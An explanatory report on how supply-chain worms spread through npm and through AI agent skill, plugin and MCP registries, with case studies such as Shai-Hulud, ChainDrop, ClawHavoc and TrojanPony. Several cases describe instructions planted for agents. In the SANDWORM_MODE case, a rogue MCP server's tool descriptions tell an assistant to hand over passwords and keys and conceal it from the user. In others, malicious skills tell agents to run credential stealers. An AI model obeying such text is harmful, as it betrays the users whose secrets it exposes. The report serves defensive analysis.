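# Could a Worm Spread Through AI Agent Skills, Tool Servers and Model Hubs?

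## What a supply-chain worm needs, and where agents get their parts

A software supply-chain worm is malware that spreads through registries, the public services where people publish software, skills or tools for others to install. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud got into more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

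AI agents are AI models that use tools to do things like run commands, edit files or send messages. They now get parts from similar places, where people publish written instructions for agents, programs that give agents new tools, and the models themselves. Other people download these, sometimes through their agents. Whether a worm could spread this way depends on practical details of each service, such as who can publish and what happens on a machine when a new item arrives.

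### Worms, malicious packages and vulnerable packages

IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces a US government glossary entry that defines a worm as a self-replicating, self-contained program that uses networks to spread. IEEE's *Worm* adds that a worm needs no host file and no action by a user, whereas a virus must attach itself to an existing program. These standard definitions come from an earlier kind of attack and don't fit Shai-Hulud well, since it travelled inside other people's packages and started when somebody installed one. CISA still called it a worm, which is reasonable because the person who installs the package sets off the copying but doesn't choose it or aim it. In this wider sense, a worm is malware that copies itself to new victims without a person directing each copy. The malware could be code, or text that an agent obeys, if obeying it includes passing the text on.

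A malicious package does not have to be a worm. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes an attack on axios, a JavaScript package, in which the attacker's release pulled in a second package that installed a remote-access trojan (a program that gives an outsider control of the machine). The description does not mention the trojan publishing further packages. The attack's reach therefore depended on how many people installed the bad release, which can be a very large number for a popular package.

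A vulnerable package, unlike malware, contains a mistake that does no harm until someone exploits it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy*, the maintainers of the official registry for MCP servers, a kind of agent tool, remove malware whatever the publisher's intentions but leave up servers that merely have security holes. A hole can let a worm in but doesn't copy itself, so a count of vulnerable packages is weak evidence about worms.

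### Four conditions for self-copying

For malware to copy itself through a registry, four things have to be true together:

1. The item runs, or an agent obeys it, on arrival.
2. It meets authority to publish.
3. Others fetch what it publishes.
4. The copy stays intact.

Until recently, npm met the arrival condition by default. Installing a package also ran any setup scripts that came with it and those of its transitive dependencies, which are packages a project uses only because something else in it needs them. Version 12 of the npm program ended this in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that these scripts now run only where a project has explicitly allowed them. The condition can still be met, because some popular packages rely on install scripts and their users will approve them. A package's ordinary code also still runs once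 somebody uses the program. GitHub, which runs npm, says attackers use install scripts to avoid waiting for that. There is no equivalent switch for text, which an agent can read and act on without running a script.

Authority to publish usually means a publishing credential, a token or login that lets its holder release new versions under an account's name. CERT/CC, the vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reports in *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) that Shai-Hulud looked for credentials on the machines it reached and used them to publish itself onward. The worm can't spread this way through somebody who installs packages but never publishes any, though it may still steal from them. CERT/CC advised developers to keep untrusted code away from publishing credentials. Since May 2026, GitHub has let npm maintainers opt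 into staged publishing, under which a new version waits until a person approves it with a second login step. GitHub expects tokens that skip this step to stop being able to publish directly around January 2027. A worm that reaches an agent may not even need to steal a credential, because the agent's session already carries the authority to publish if the owner has allowed it.

Attackers hope that many projects will adopt a malicious release before anyone notices it. To reduce this risk, GitHub changed Dependabot, its service for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days after a release before proposing it, except for security fixes. The delay helps only if somebody examines the release in the meantime.

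Code can meet the last condition easily, because a program can copy its own bytes exactly. But when instructions pass through a language model, the model may shorten them, reword them or refuse to repeat them. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of still working. The chance that one line of descent survives ten copies is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 50% per copy, it is about one in a thousand. A real outbreak would branch, so it could continue even if many lines failed, but unreliable copying is still a problem for a text worm that Shai-Hulud never had. Text that travels as a whole file mostly avoids this problem.

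The reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infection causes, depends on all four conditions. A defender who reliably blocks any one of them stops the worm from spreading but doesn't prevent the damage to the first victim.

### Where agents get their parts

Agents' other parts rely heavily on npm, so the way it handles publishing and updates matters beyond JavaScript. Anyone with an account can publish a package without prior human review, although npm does scan for malware. GitHub has also added a safeguard against stolen accounts. When the owner of a high-impact account changes its email address or uses a recovery code, npm makes the account read-only for 72 hours. Updates arrive when a developer or an automated service requests newer versions. Between updates, a lock file can record a fingerprint of each package's contents, so that a later install gets the same bytes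 or fails.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. The AI company Anthropic presented the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (October 2025) and made it an open standard that December. The standard's site, Agent Skills, describes three stages of loading. At startup the agent reads only the name and description of each available skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the full instructions. It then follows them, sometimes running the bundled scripts. So some of the publisher's text reaches the agent even if nobody uses the skill. *Skills registry threat models* (2026), which compares skill registries with package registries, makes two points that bear on the arrival condition. An active skill has whatever permissions the user has already granted to the session. A skill can also call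 for packages from npm and its counterparts in other languages, so it inherits any weakness in those registries.

Many skill registries are little more than lists of repositories on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, so whoever controls the GitHub account can publish. According to *Skills registry threat models*, the curators of such lists look at names and descriptions but not at contents. ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, has more safeguards. It is open to publishing, but OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* lists upload gates, automated checks, user reports and moderators. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says the automated checks combine several scanners and mainly test whether a skill's contents fit its publisher's stated purpose. OpenClaw warns that a pass is no guarantee. According to its *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can hide a listing or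 ban an account and revoke its tokens.

Skills look weakest beside packages in how they handle updates. ClawHub keeps each published version as a fixed record, but *Skills registry threat models* finds that in most skill formats a "version" is whatever the repository holds at the moment of download. It also finds that automatic updates commonly go through without a new prompt, even when the new version requests more access. Waiting periods like Dependabot's are still uncommon. For registries that issue their own credentials, the paper warns against a single long-lived token that covers everything the account can publish, with no second login step.

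Some agents can search a skill registry and install from it without asking the user. *Skills registry threat models* cites experiments from *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* in which four models picked an adversarially worded variant of a skill over an equivalent original 77.6% of the time on average. The models were given both versions, so the experiments don't show how often an agent would come across such a variant, but they suggest that leaving the choice to the agent does little to keep such variants from being installed.

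An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the server starts, it sends descriptions of its tools, which the model reads to decide what to call. A server therefore supplies both code and text that the model reads. Users mostly find servers through listing sites. Song and colleagues studied three, which held over 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 servers by June 2025. They submitted a test server modelled on an attack, and all three sites accepted it. The server was harmless and its documentation said so, so the result is good evidence that the sites accept nearly anything, but weaker evidence that they would have missed working malware.

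The Model Context Protocol project launched a preview of its official registry in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The registry holds no code. Its entries point to packages on npm, on its Python counterpart PyPI or on Docker Hub, or to servers that run remotely. The project leaves code scanning to those package registries and to downstream marketplaces. The maintainers check that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, which helps against impostors but not against a worm that publishes with the real owner's stolen login. Song and colleagues point out that two common ways of launching a server download it again at every run, so a changed version can arrive without any action by the user.

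In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can bundle skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Users install plugins from Anthropic's marketplace or from custom ones. Anthropic's *Discover plugins* tells them to read what a plugin contains before installing it, partly because it may run hooks and servers. Review in a custom marketplace is up to whoever runs it. According to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, plugins update automatically by default if they come from official marketplaces, but not if they come from third-party ones. Automatic updates give users quick fixes from the source they have most reason to trust, but would deliver a bad release from that source just as quickly.

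An instruction file is a text file that an agent reads at the start of its work and treats as guidance from its owner. One common format is AGENTS.md, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a simple, open way to give agents instructions for a particular project. These files have no registry. They are stored in the project's repository, where anyone who can change the repository can change them, and they get only the review that the project gives its other files. People receive new text whenever they update their copy of the project. A worm would need permission to write to shared repositories, which coding agents often have for their ordinary work. Shared prompts are distributed even less formally, as people copy them from websites and from each other. A copied prompt doesn't change afterwards unless a program fetches it by name from a prompt-sharing service.

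Model hubs are sites such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models and datasets. Anyone with an account can upload, and Hugging Face scans uploads automatically. A model's weights are numbers, but some older file formats can also carry code that runs when a program opens the file. Newer formats store only numbers. Some models come with their own loading code, which the user has to agree to run. A program that requests a model without naming a fixed version usually gets the current one. People also make new models by further training existing ones, and a flaw in the original may survive in the new model. This is not a worm by itself, because a person decides to train and publish each new model.

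### Exposure and infection

A dependency graph maps which published items use which others. It shows each item's exposure, which is everything a bad version of that item could reach, whether or not any of it becomes infected. Exposure can be much larger than actual infection, as an example with five imaginary packages shows. In this example, a worm has stolen the credential for package A and published a bad version.

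| Package | Uses | What its maintainer did | Has the worm published a bad version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | Lost a credential to the worm | Yes |
| B | A | Installed the bad A on a machine with no publishing credential | No |
| C | A | Installed the bad A on a machine with a credential for C and E | Yes |
| D | B, and so A | Kept to an older version of A | No |
| E | nothing | Has the same maintainer as C | Yes |

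In the graph, B, C and D are exposed to A. Of these, only C became infected. E also became infected, but the graph doesn't show this because E is connected to A by one person's credential, not by any use of A's code. So a dependency graph overstates a worm's spread through dependencies and misses its spread through credentials. Exposure still matters, because a user who installs B today may also get the bad A and lose data, even though B's own code is clean.

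Adding accounts to the map would help, and npm lists each package's maintainers. But outsiders can't see which machines hold which credentials, or which maintainers must approve a release by hand.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Fairly few studies examine attacks on the agent ecosystem as a whole. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how slowly the threat unfolds. Only 6.3% of the placements concerned slow-moving threats to the upper layers, which are coordination between agents, the ecosystem of tools and suppliers, and governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact figure may be somewhat off, but the gap in research is large.

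Incident reports are the best evidence that a worm can spread, since any worm that spread in the wild must have met all four conditions at least once. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because investigators count only what they detect. A registry with no reported worm may be resistant, or it may have been lucky or poorly monitored. Dependency graphs cover whole registries and show exposure, as defined in the table above. Records of which models were derived from which provide similar information for model hubs, to the extent that publishers fill them in.

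Controlled experiments can separately test conditions that incident reports do not separate, especially whether agents obey a text and whether the text survives copying. The experimenter usually supplies the other conditions by giving the agent permission to send or publish and arranging for other agents to read the result. A high success rate is therefore conditional on that permission and on other agents reading the result, both of which may be rare outside the laboratory. Epidemic models use rates for each step to calculate whether an outbreak would grow, so their results are only as good as those rates. Tests of defences measure how often a control stops the attacks that the testers tried, but an attacker who knows about the control will probably try something else.

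## Case reports of worms in npm

Between September 2025 and October 2026, security companies reported about a dozen worms or attempted worms in npm. Nearly all spread as Shai-Hulud did, using publishing credentials stolen from developers' machines or from build servers (machines that test and publish software automatically). The cases differ more in how the first infected release got into npm and how quickly somebody stopped the spread.

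### Autumn 2025

The original Shai-Hulud entered npm through compromised maintainer accounts, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker most likely began with a single developer's package. The worm then infected every package that each stolen credential could publish. GitHub learned of it on 14 September 2025, removed the infected releases and blocked uploads that contained the malware. GitHub believes that without this response the attacks could have gone on endlessly, partly because the worm stole credentials for other services as well as npm. GitHub is assessing its own response here, and the claim can't be tested.

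CISA's figure of more than 500 infected packages is probably too high. *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, a news summary from Briefly, gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so CISA may have counted versions rather than packages.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 broke out on 24 November 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) merges lists from seven security vendors and reports at least 796 packages and 1,092 infected versions. Together, the packages had over 20 million weekly downloads. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traced the first infection to a malicious change in a repository of AsyncAPI, a software project. PostHog, one of the companies hit, later reported that attackers had stolen its npm token through a similar malicious change, so the worm probably had more than one entry point.

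On each machine where it found an npm token, this worm could infect up to 100 of the token owner's packages. It copied itself from its own file and needed no contact with the attacker, so shutting down the attacker's servers would not have stopped it. The last infected release that Datadog Security Labs saw came out at 18:00 UTC on the same day, perhaps because npm had intervened by then. Machines that had already downloaded the malware were still a problem, and new batches of stolen data were still appearing on GitHub a day later.

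npm had announced that it would revoke an older type of token on 9 December. Eriksen, in *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, reads the timing as an attempt to get in one more hit before the deadline. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, records further Shai-Hulud activity in December.

### Spring 2026

On 20 March 2026, Aikido noticed that dozens of packages from several organisations had received unauthorised updates containing the same hidden code. *CanisterWorm*, a report by the security company Mend, attributes the updates to TeamPCP, a group that had also breached the security scanner Trivy that month. The worm left a backdoor on Linux machines that survived restarts. Aikido found that installation appeared to succeed normally on every system, so victims had little reason to look. In April, Aikido found another worm in a release of Bitwarden's command-line password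 manager. This worm spread through its victims' own npm packages.

The wave of 11 May reached software that AI developers use. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts over 170 npm packages, two PyPI packages and 404 malicious versions, including software kits from Mistral AI and a package from Guardrails AI. SafeDep calls it the first campaign to span npm and PyPI. It also started in a new way that didn't require a stolen credential. Akamai explains that the attackers exploited a flaw in how a project automatically handled proposed changes. TeamPCP claimed responsibility for this wave too. JFrog, a software company, reports that all the malicious packages were flagged within 24 hours of publication.

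About a week later, an attacker used one compromised maintainer account to push 639 malicious versions of packages from AntV, a family of charting tools, in a single hour. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that defenders halted this attack quickly. On 19 May, npm cancelled every write token of a newer type that let its holder skip the second login step, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. The attacks continued in June, when JFrog disclosed a worm called IronWorm and another called Miasma infected 32 packages under Red Hat's name within 72 seconds, according to CyberSensus' *Two Separate npm Attacks, One Very Bad Week for Developers*.

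These speeds are weak evidence of how fast a worm spreads between victims, because a program with a credential that covers many packages can publish to all of them almost at once. The 639 malicious versions that one account published in an hour don't show that the worm passed from one victim to another 639 times. Better evidence would be a case where packages with unrelated owners were compromised one after another.

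### ChainDrop

The ChainDrop worm of 4 August 2026 began with the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a widely used storage library. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) dates the first malicious change to 09:02 UTC. Six minutes later, a comment from the same account warned people not to merge or publish anything until someone had investigated, but the infected version of keyv was still published at 09:35.

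According to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, the attacker infected 11 packages by hand, all from that one developer's projects, and the worm infected another 433 using credentials from the organisations that owned them. The first of the 433 appeared at 09:38, three minutes after the infected keyv. By 10:39 the worm had reached several companies' internal design and development kits. npm began removing releases at about that time and restored keyv's previous version around 11:15, but new infections continued until at least 13:20. When Likhith updated the count at 18:10, npm had restored all 11 of the original packages, but two of the worm's releases were still the current versions of their packages.

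The attacker published keyv through the project's own release process, so the package had a valid and accurate provenance record (a signed statement of where and how it was built) even though it was unsafe.

ChainDrop also spread despite two changes that npm had already made. It started through install scripts, which npm had stopped running by default in version 12 a month earlier. Older versions were still vulnerable, and Microsoft advised developers to update. Datadog Security Labs found that the worm's general method of publishing worked only with tokens that skip the second login step. npm had cancelled such tokens in May, so maintainers had evidently made new ones.

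Reports of ChainDrop's size vary widely. Microsoft reported more than 400 packages. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* noted that trackers' counts ranged from roughly 400 to over 2,200 "packages and artifacts", which are different units. The figure of 1,300 seems to come from an early count by Aikido, which IT Pro and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* repeated. CSA Singapore, the country's cybersecurity agency, gave a similar number in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026). The security company Integrity360 published the highest count of versions.

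| Who counted | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Over 400 | – |
| StepSecurity (Likhith) | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido, as given by IT Pro | 444 | 1,381 |
| Aikido, as given by TechRadar | 868 | 1,381 |
| CSA Singapore | – | Over 1,300 |
| Integrity360 | 452 | 2,251 |

The figures "over 400" and 444 refer to packages, while "over 1,300" refers to versions, which TechRadar's headline mistakenly called packages. The number of versions rose from 1,381 to more than 2,200, probably because the worm was still publishing while people counted. The figure of 868 packages doesn't match any other count and was probably provisional or a mistake. The best estimate is about 450 packages and 2,200 versions.

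Likhith attributes the roughly five versions per package to the worm republishing dozens of old versions of some packages. Microsoft and Datadog, which both analyzed the code, say it modified only a package's latest release, so some of the extra versions may come from the worm infecting the same package repeatedly.

Far fewer than 444 victims lost a publishing credential. In Likhith's breakdown, 407 of the worm's 433 packages are in 14 namespaces (groups of packages that share an owner's prefix), and one company's namespace accounts for 141 of them. The worm hit two namespaces, with 152 packages between them, in the same minute, so it may have used a single credential for both. The remaining 26 packages belong to no namespace. The worm still spread between unrelated organisations, but on these figures it may have needed only a few dozen credentials, perhaps fewer.

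### September and October 2026

In early September, four npm packages turned out to contain the same malware as the AntV wave, 111 days after it had last appeared. Woollacott reports that the releases had passed npm's new scan, which holds each upload for five to fifteen minutes. Eriksen complained that the malware was already well known, with a public fingerprint and months of write-ups. It should have been very easy to detect, even for a scanner that can't catch everything.

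Later that month, a different worm appeared in npm and PyPI at the same time, in packages from MemTensor, whose product MemOS gives AI agents a memory. Zanki (2026) reported it on 23 September for the security company Socket, in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*. According to 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, the malicious releases had appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC that morning, and the attacker had added the code through a maintainer's GitHub account. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, adds that the attacker took the project's publishing tokens from its automated release process. How the attacker first got permission to change the project's code remains unconfirmed.

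The malware was designed as a worm, with code for publishing itself to both registries, but Aikido found no sign that it had done so, and it is not known to have spread beyond its first victim. The confirmed damage was three npm releases and one PyPI release, which both registries had withdrawn by 28 September. The malware ran when somebody used the software, not through an install script, so npm's new default would not have blocked it.

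On 8 October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported a ChainDrop variant in one version of Tensorlake's official SDK. The attacker must have had some way to publish as Tensorlake. *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026) notes that this variant went back to using an install script. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that npm pulled the release. Cleanup was riskier than usual because the malware could delete a victim's files if the victim revoked a stolen GitHub token before removing the malware.

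Tensorlake is also the most recent case in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026), an overview from 21 October. "Routine" fairly describes how often these attacks occur, but it describes how far they spread less well, since the last three cases involved seven confirmed packages in total.

### Downloads and infections

News reports often measure a worm by the downloads of the packages it got into. For ChainDrop, they usually gave a figure of about two billion downloads a month, but the worm infected far fewer machines than that.

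The download totals cover a package's normal traffic over a week or a month, while the infected version was available only briefly. Keyv had 153.7 million weekly downloads, and its infected version was current for about 100 minutes, or 1% of a week. If downloads arrive evenly, about 1.5 million occurred in that time. Most of those would have been for older versions, because the infected release was the first of a new major version and projects usually accept automatic updates only within the major version they already use. Lock files hold many other projects to exact versions.

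Adding up the downloads of several packages inflates the total further. The three most popular packages in ChainDrop had 153.7, 149.9 and 147.6 million weekly downloads. These numbers are close largely because one package installs the next as a dependency, so a single installation can count three times. Build servers also download the same packages again for every build. A download infects a machine only if the malicious code then runs.

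Download figures can be far higher than the number of infections researchers find. For the wave of 11 May, the security company OX Security added up 518 million monthly downloads, but found 379 GitHub repositories with stolen credentials. For ChainDrop, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 453 such repositories under only five accounts, and saw the worm run in 10 separate environments. Unit 42 doesn't see every network, so the true number of environments is certainly higher, but it would have to be many millions of times higher to come near the download figures.

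Reported download totals are inconsistent. An early report on Shai-Hulud 2.0, *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025), counted 132 million monthly downloads for 425 packages, or about 30 million a week. Datadog later gave a lower figure, "over 20 million" a week, for 796 packages. Downloads can also occur without a real attack. In November 2025, researchers at the security company Veracode reported a malicious npm package with 206,000 downloads, and GitHub then explained that its own security team had planted it as an exercise, according to Hackread's *Fake NPM Package With 206K Downloads Targeted GitHub for Credentials* (2025).

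Download counts are still a rough measure of how much harm a popular package could do if its infected version stayed up for weeks.

### Where the worms touched AI tools

Several of these worms stole from AI tools, changed the tools' settings or ran when the tools started. In the cases described here, ordinary code did the copying, using stolen credentials. No copy was shown to have spread because a model followed instructions to pass it on.

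The most common contact between these worms and AI tools is theft. The April worm in Bitwarden's tool took credentials for AI coding tools, and Unit 42 lists AI coding assistants among ChainDrop's targets. Cross reports that the Tensorlake variant targeted the settings of Anthropic's Claude. The MemTensor malware looked for Hugging Face tokens, although the publishing code Antipov describes was for npm and PyPI. A stolen key to an AI service lets the thief run up the owner's bill or misuse the account. It doesn't let a worm publish a package, so this theft adds to the damage without helping the worm spread.

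ChainDrop's changes to settings matter more. With stolen GitHub credentials, it could add files to a victim's repositories that started the malware when another developer opened the project in the editor Visual Studio Code or began a session in Claude Code. Datadog found that it could do this in up to 50 branches (parallel versions) of a repository. Microsoft describes this as an additional infection path from developer to developer. The path requires neither npm nor an installation. As with shared instruction files, the infection travels in a project's repository.

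Unit 42 notes that nothing runs until a developer opens the project or starts a session, and that in the build it examined, only the Visual Studio Code route reached working malware. Even if the Claude Code route had worked, Claude Code would have run the malware as an automatic startup command, without involving the model. The published counts don't separate infections that began with opening a project or starting a session from those that began with an installation, so it isn't clear whether anyone was infected the first way.

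ChainDrop also put an AI assistant's name on its changes to repositories, as Safety's *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* describes. The name disguised the changes, since developers are now used to automated changes from coding assistants and may look at them less closely.

The MemTensor malware depended more directly on an agent. Its npm version started when the OpenClaw agent started or looked something up in its memory. 林 adds that each lookup gave the malware the user's current prompt. The agent's normal operation therefore met the arrival condition, but again the model didn't have to follow any instructions.

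SANDWORM_MODE is the only worm in this section that tried to give instructions to a model. It added a rogue MCP server to the victim's AI tools. The server's tool descriptions instructed the assistant to collect passwords and keys, hand them over and not tell the user. The worm used this text to try to steal secrets, but the text didn't instruct the assistant to copy it, and the worm still relied on ordinary code to spread. The design doesn't show how often assistants complied.

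Worms have already infected some of the components that agents use. Besides the Mistral AI and Guardrails AI packages, OX Security's list for the May wave includes two npm packages whose names suggest that they are MCP servers. Infecting them required no new technique, because they were published on npm like any other package. Agents may also have contributed to the spread without anyone recording it. Coding agents often install packages for their users, and package counts don't show whether a person or an agent started the installation.

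### What the reports miss

Failed worms are hard to recognise because malware that never finds a usable publishing credential looks much like an ordinary credential stealer. The Hacker News called the MemTensor malware a "credential stealer" in its headline, *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), while Antipov's headline called it a worm, and both labels are defensible. Analysts knew it could copy itself only because they had read its code. Other failed worms are probably recorded as ordinary malicious packages, so the records can't be used to calculate how often worms succeed.

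Analysts who read a worm's code can still disagree about what it would have done. Microsoft and Unit 42 both report that ChainDrop shut itself down on Russian-language computers, but Datadog examined the same language check and concluded that it could never take effect. Details like this affect how many machines a worm could infect.

Some infections go unnoticed for a long time. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages, none of them worms, from a campaign that began in August 2023 and made the news only in October 2026. Worms are easier to notice because hundreds of unexpected releases in one morning set off alarms, as happened in November 2025 and again with ChainDrop. A worm that published slowly, to a few packages at a time, would be harder to notice.

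Estimates of victim numbers depend on what the malware leaves in public. Shai-Hulud 2.0 posted stolen data in public GitHub repositories, so Datadog could count over 14,000 repositories from more than 500 users at over 150 organisations. Datadog treats the number of users as a minimum, because the worm sometimes posted one victim's data through another victim's account. One account could also have many repositories, so the number of repositories isn't a count of victims. TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* found over 2,200 repositories of stolen data from the AntV wave. ChainDrop normally sent its stolen data, encrypted, to the attacker's own server and used public repositories only as a fallback. Its small public trace could mean that it had few victims, or that most of the stolen data went to that server, where outsiders couldn't count it.

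## Case reports from skill, plugin and tool registries

The npm worms reached agents' tools because developers publish many of those tools on npm. Registries built for agents have also had malware, and in large quantities since January 2026, but none of the cases below is a confirmed worm. In most of them, an attacker uploaded malicious items, sometimes hundreds, and people installed them. The two cases closest to a worm were a skill with instructions for agents to recruit other agents and a campaign that used a stolen login to put malware into 20 of a developer's existing projects.

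### ClawHavoc

In late January and early February 2026, attackers uploaded many malicious skills to ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. A typical malicious skill looked useful and had professional documentation, but told the user to first install a separate program that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

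Many of the skills were near-duplicates. Koi lists 57 fake YouTube tools and 29 imitations of ClawHub's installation tool, and most of the names differ only in a random ending. The count therefore mostly measures how much the attackers uploaded.

Other counts of the same wave are quite different. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, found 28 skills and then a group of 386, all connected to the same server. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives the highest count and ties the skills to 12 accounts, one of which published 677 of them. Koi later repeated its scan on a larger registry.

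| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub |
| OpenSourceMalware | 27 January to 2 February | 28, then 386 | Skills that share one attacker's server |
| VPN Central | By 5 February | 1,184 | Packages tied to 12 accounts |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub |

The counts of 341, 824 and 1,184 don't show steady growth, because the highest is eleven days older than the 824. The 1,184 also looks too high for a count of skills that were live at the time. The security company Snyk found that daily submissions had passed 500 by early February, so ClawHub probably held about 5,000 skills on 5 February, and 1,184 would be nearly a quarter of them. The shares in Koi's two scans were 12% and 8%, and the security company Bitdefender reported about 17% for the skills it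 analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42. The most likely explanation is that the 1,184 includes packages that ClawHub had already removed, or repeated uploads of the same skill.

The increase in Koi's own count of malicious skills from 341 to 824 reflects real growth, but the registry grew faster, so the malicious share fell. These figures are also old. *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026) put ClawHub at over 70,000 skills in June, several times the number Koi had scanned.

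Taking down a skill didn't stop the people behind it. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake ClawHub tool that the registry removed on 3 February, but a variant with a slightly different name was still up and had nearly 100 installations. That small number is one of the few installation figures for an individual ClawHavoc skill.

### The cloned Paperclip skills

A figure of 1.7 million comes from a different registry, skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that on 2 July 2026 an attacker copied the entire project of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a look-alike name. The copy's skills were on skills.sh by 5 July, still harmless copies of the originals. On 11 July the attacker changed them to direct agents to download and run a credential stealer. The skills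 already ranked eighth on the site's trending list that day.

The skills stayed up for another three weeks. Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. In July, the same attacker had also put two packages with similar malware on PyPI, where defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The comparison covers only one attacker, but it is fairly direct, and detection was much slower on the skill registry. Inspecting the skills when they first appeared would have found nothing, because their contents changed later, while the listing kept its name and installation count.

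The 1.7 million is the sum of the installation counters for all the skills in the family, and Zenity Labs warns that it isn't a number of users. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installations and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, several counters stood at nearly 300,000 each. The simplest explanation is that people usually installed the whole set and skills.sh counted each installation six times. If so, the set had fewer than 300,000 installations.

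Even that number may be too high. One of the skills showed 2,264 installations on 5 July, only three days after an unknown account copied the project. The attacker may have inflated the counter, although Zenity Labs doesn't allege this. Installing a skill didn't necessarily run the malware, since the hostile instructions applied mainly when an agent had to set up Paperclip itself. Zenity Labs advises people to treat a machine as compromised if the malware ran, and otherwise as exposed.

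TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* turned the figure into "1.7 million downloads" in its headline, though the article explains that this isn't a count of unique users. It adds that Zenity Labs found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, along with hundreds of empty names that someone seemed to be reserving for later attacks.

### TrojanPony

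On 26 November 2026 the security company AIR Security reported a campaign it called TrojanPony. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents since July. The copies worked like the originals but also installed MopsStealer, a Windows trojan that steals credentials.

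AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories. The headline of IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) describes them as repositories that had fallen to the attack, but the article's own breakdown is less dramatic:

- 413 forks of the malicious skills
- 51 repositories connected to a fake PC version of a video game
- 20 real projects that the attacker had hijacked
- 3 fake AI desktop apps

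A fork is a copy of a repository under another GitHub account. Making one takes a click and doesn't run any code from the repository, so the 413 forks are not a count of infected developers. Some may not have come from developers, since ThreatRoundup reports that 50 bots forked the fake game. But the forks kept the malware available after the attacker's original account was gone.

Faisal (2026) reports in *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* that five of the attacker's repositories reached GitHub's list of trending projects, with 2,482 stars (users' marks of approval) between them. AIR suspects that the attacker bought many of the stars or generated them from stolen accounts. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one of the fake skills was still on skills.sh on 29 November, with passes from three security scanners. Nobody knows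 how many machines the campaign infected.

Baskin (2026), in *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*, found a much larger set of repositories that offered this trojan as ordinary software rather than as a skill.

### postmark-mcp

The best-known malicious MCP server is older than any of these skills. In September 2025, Koi reported that an npm package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying every email sent through it to an outside address. The package let agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service, but Postmark hadn't published it. Its first 15 versions were harmless, and users who relied on them received the malicious version as a normal update.

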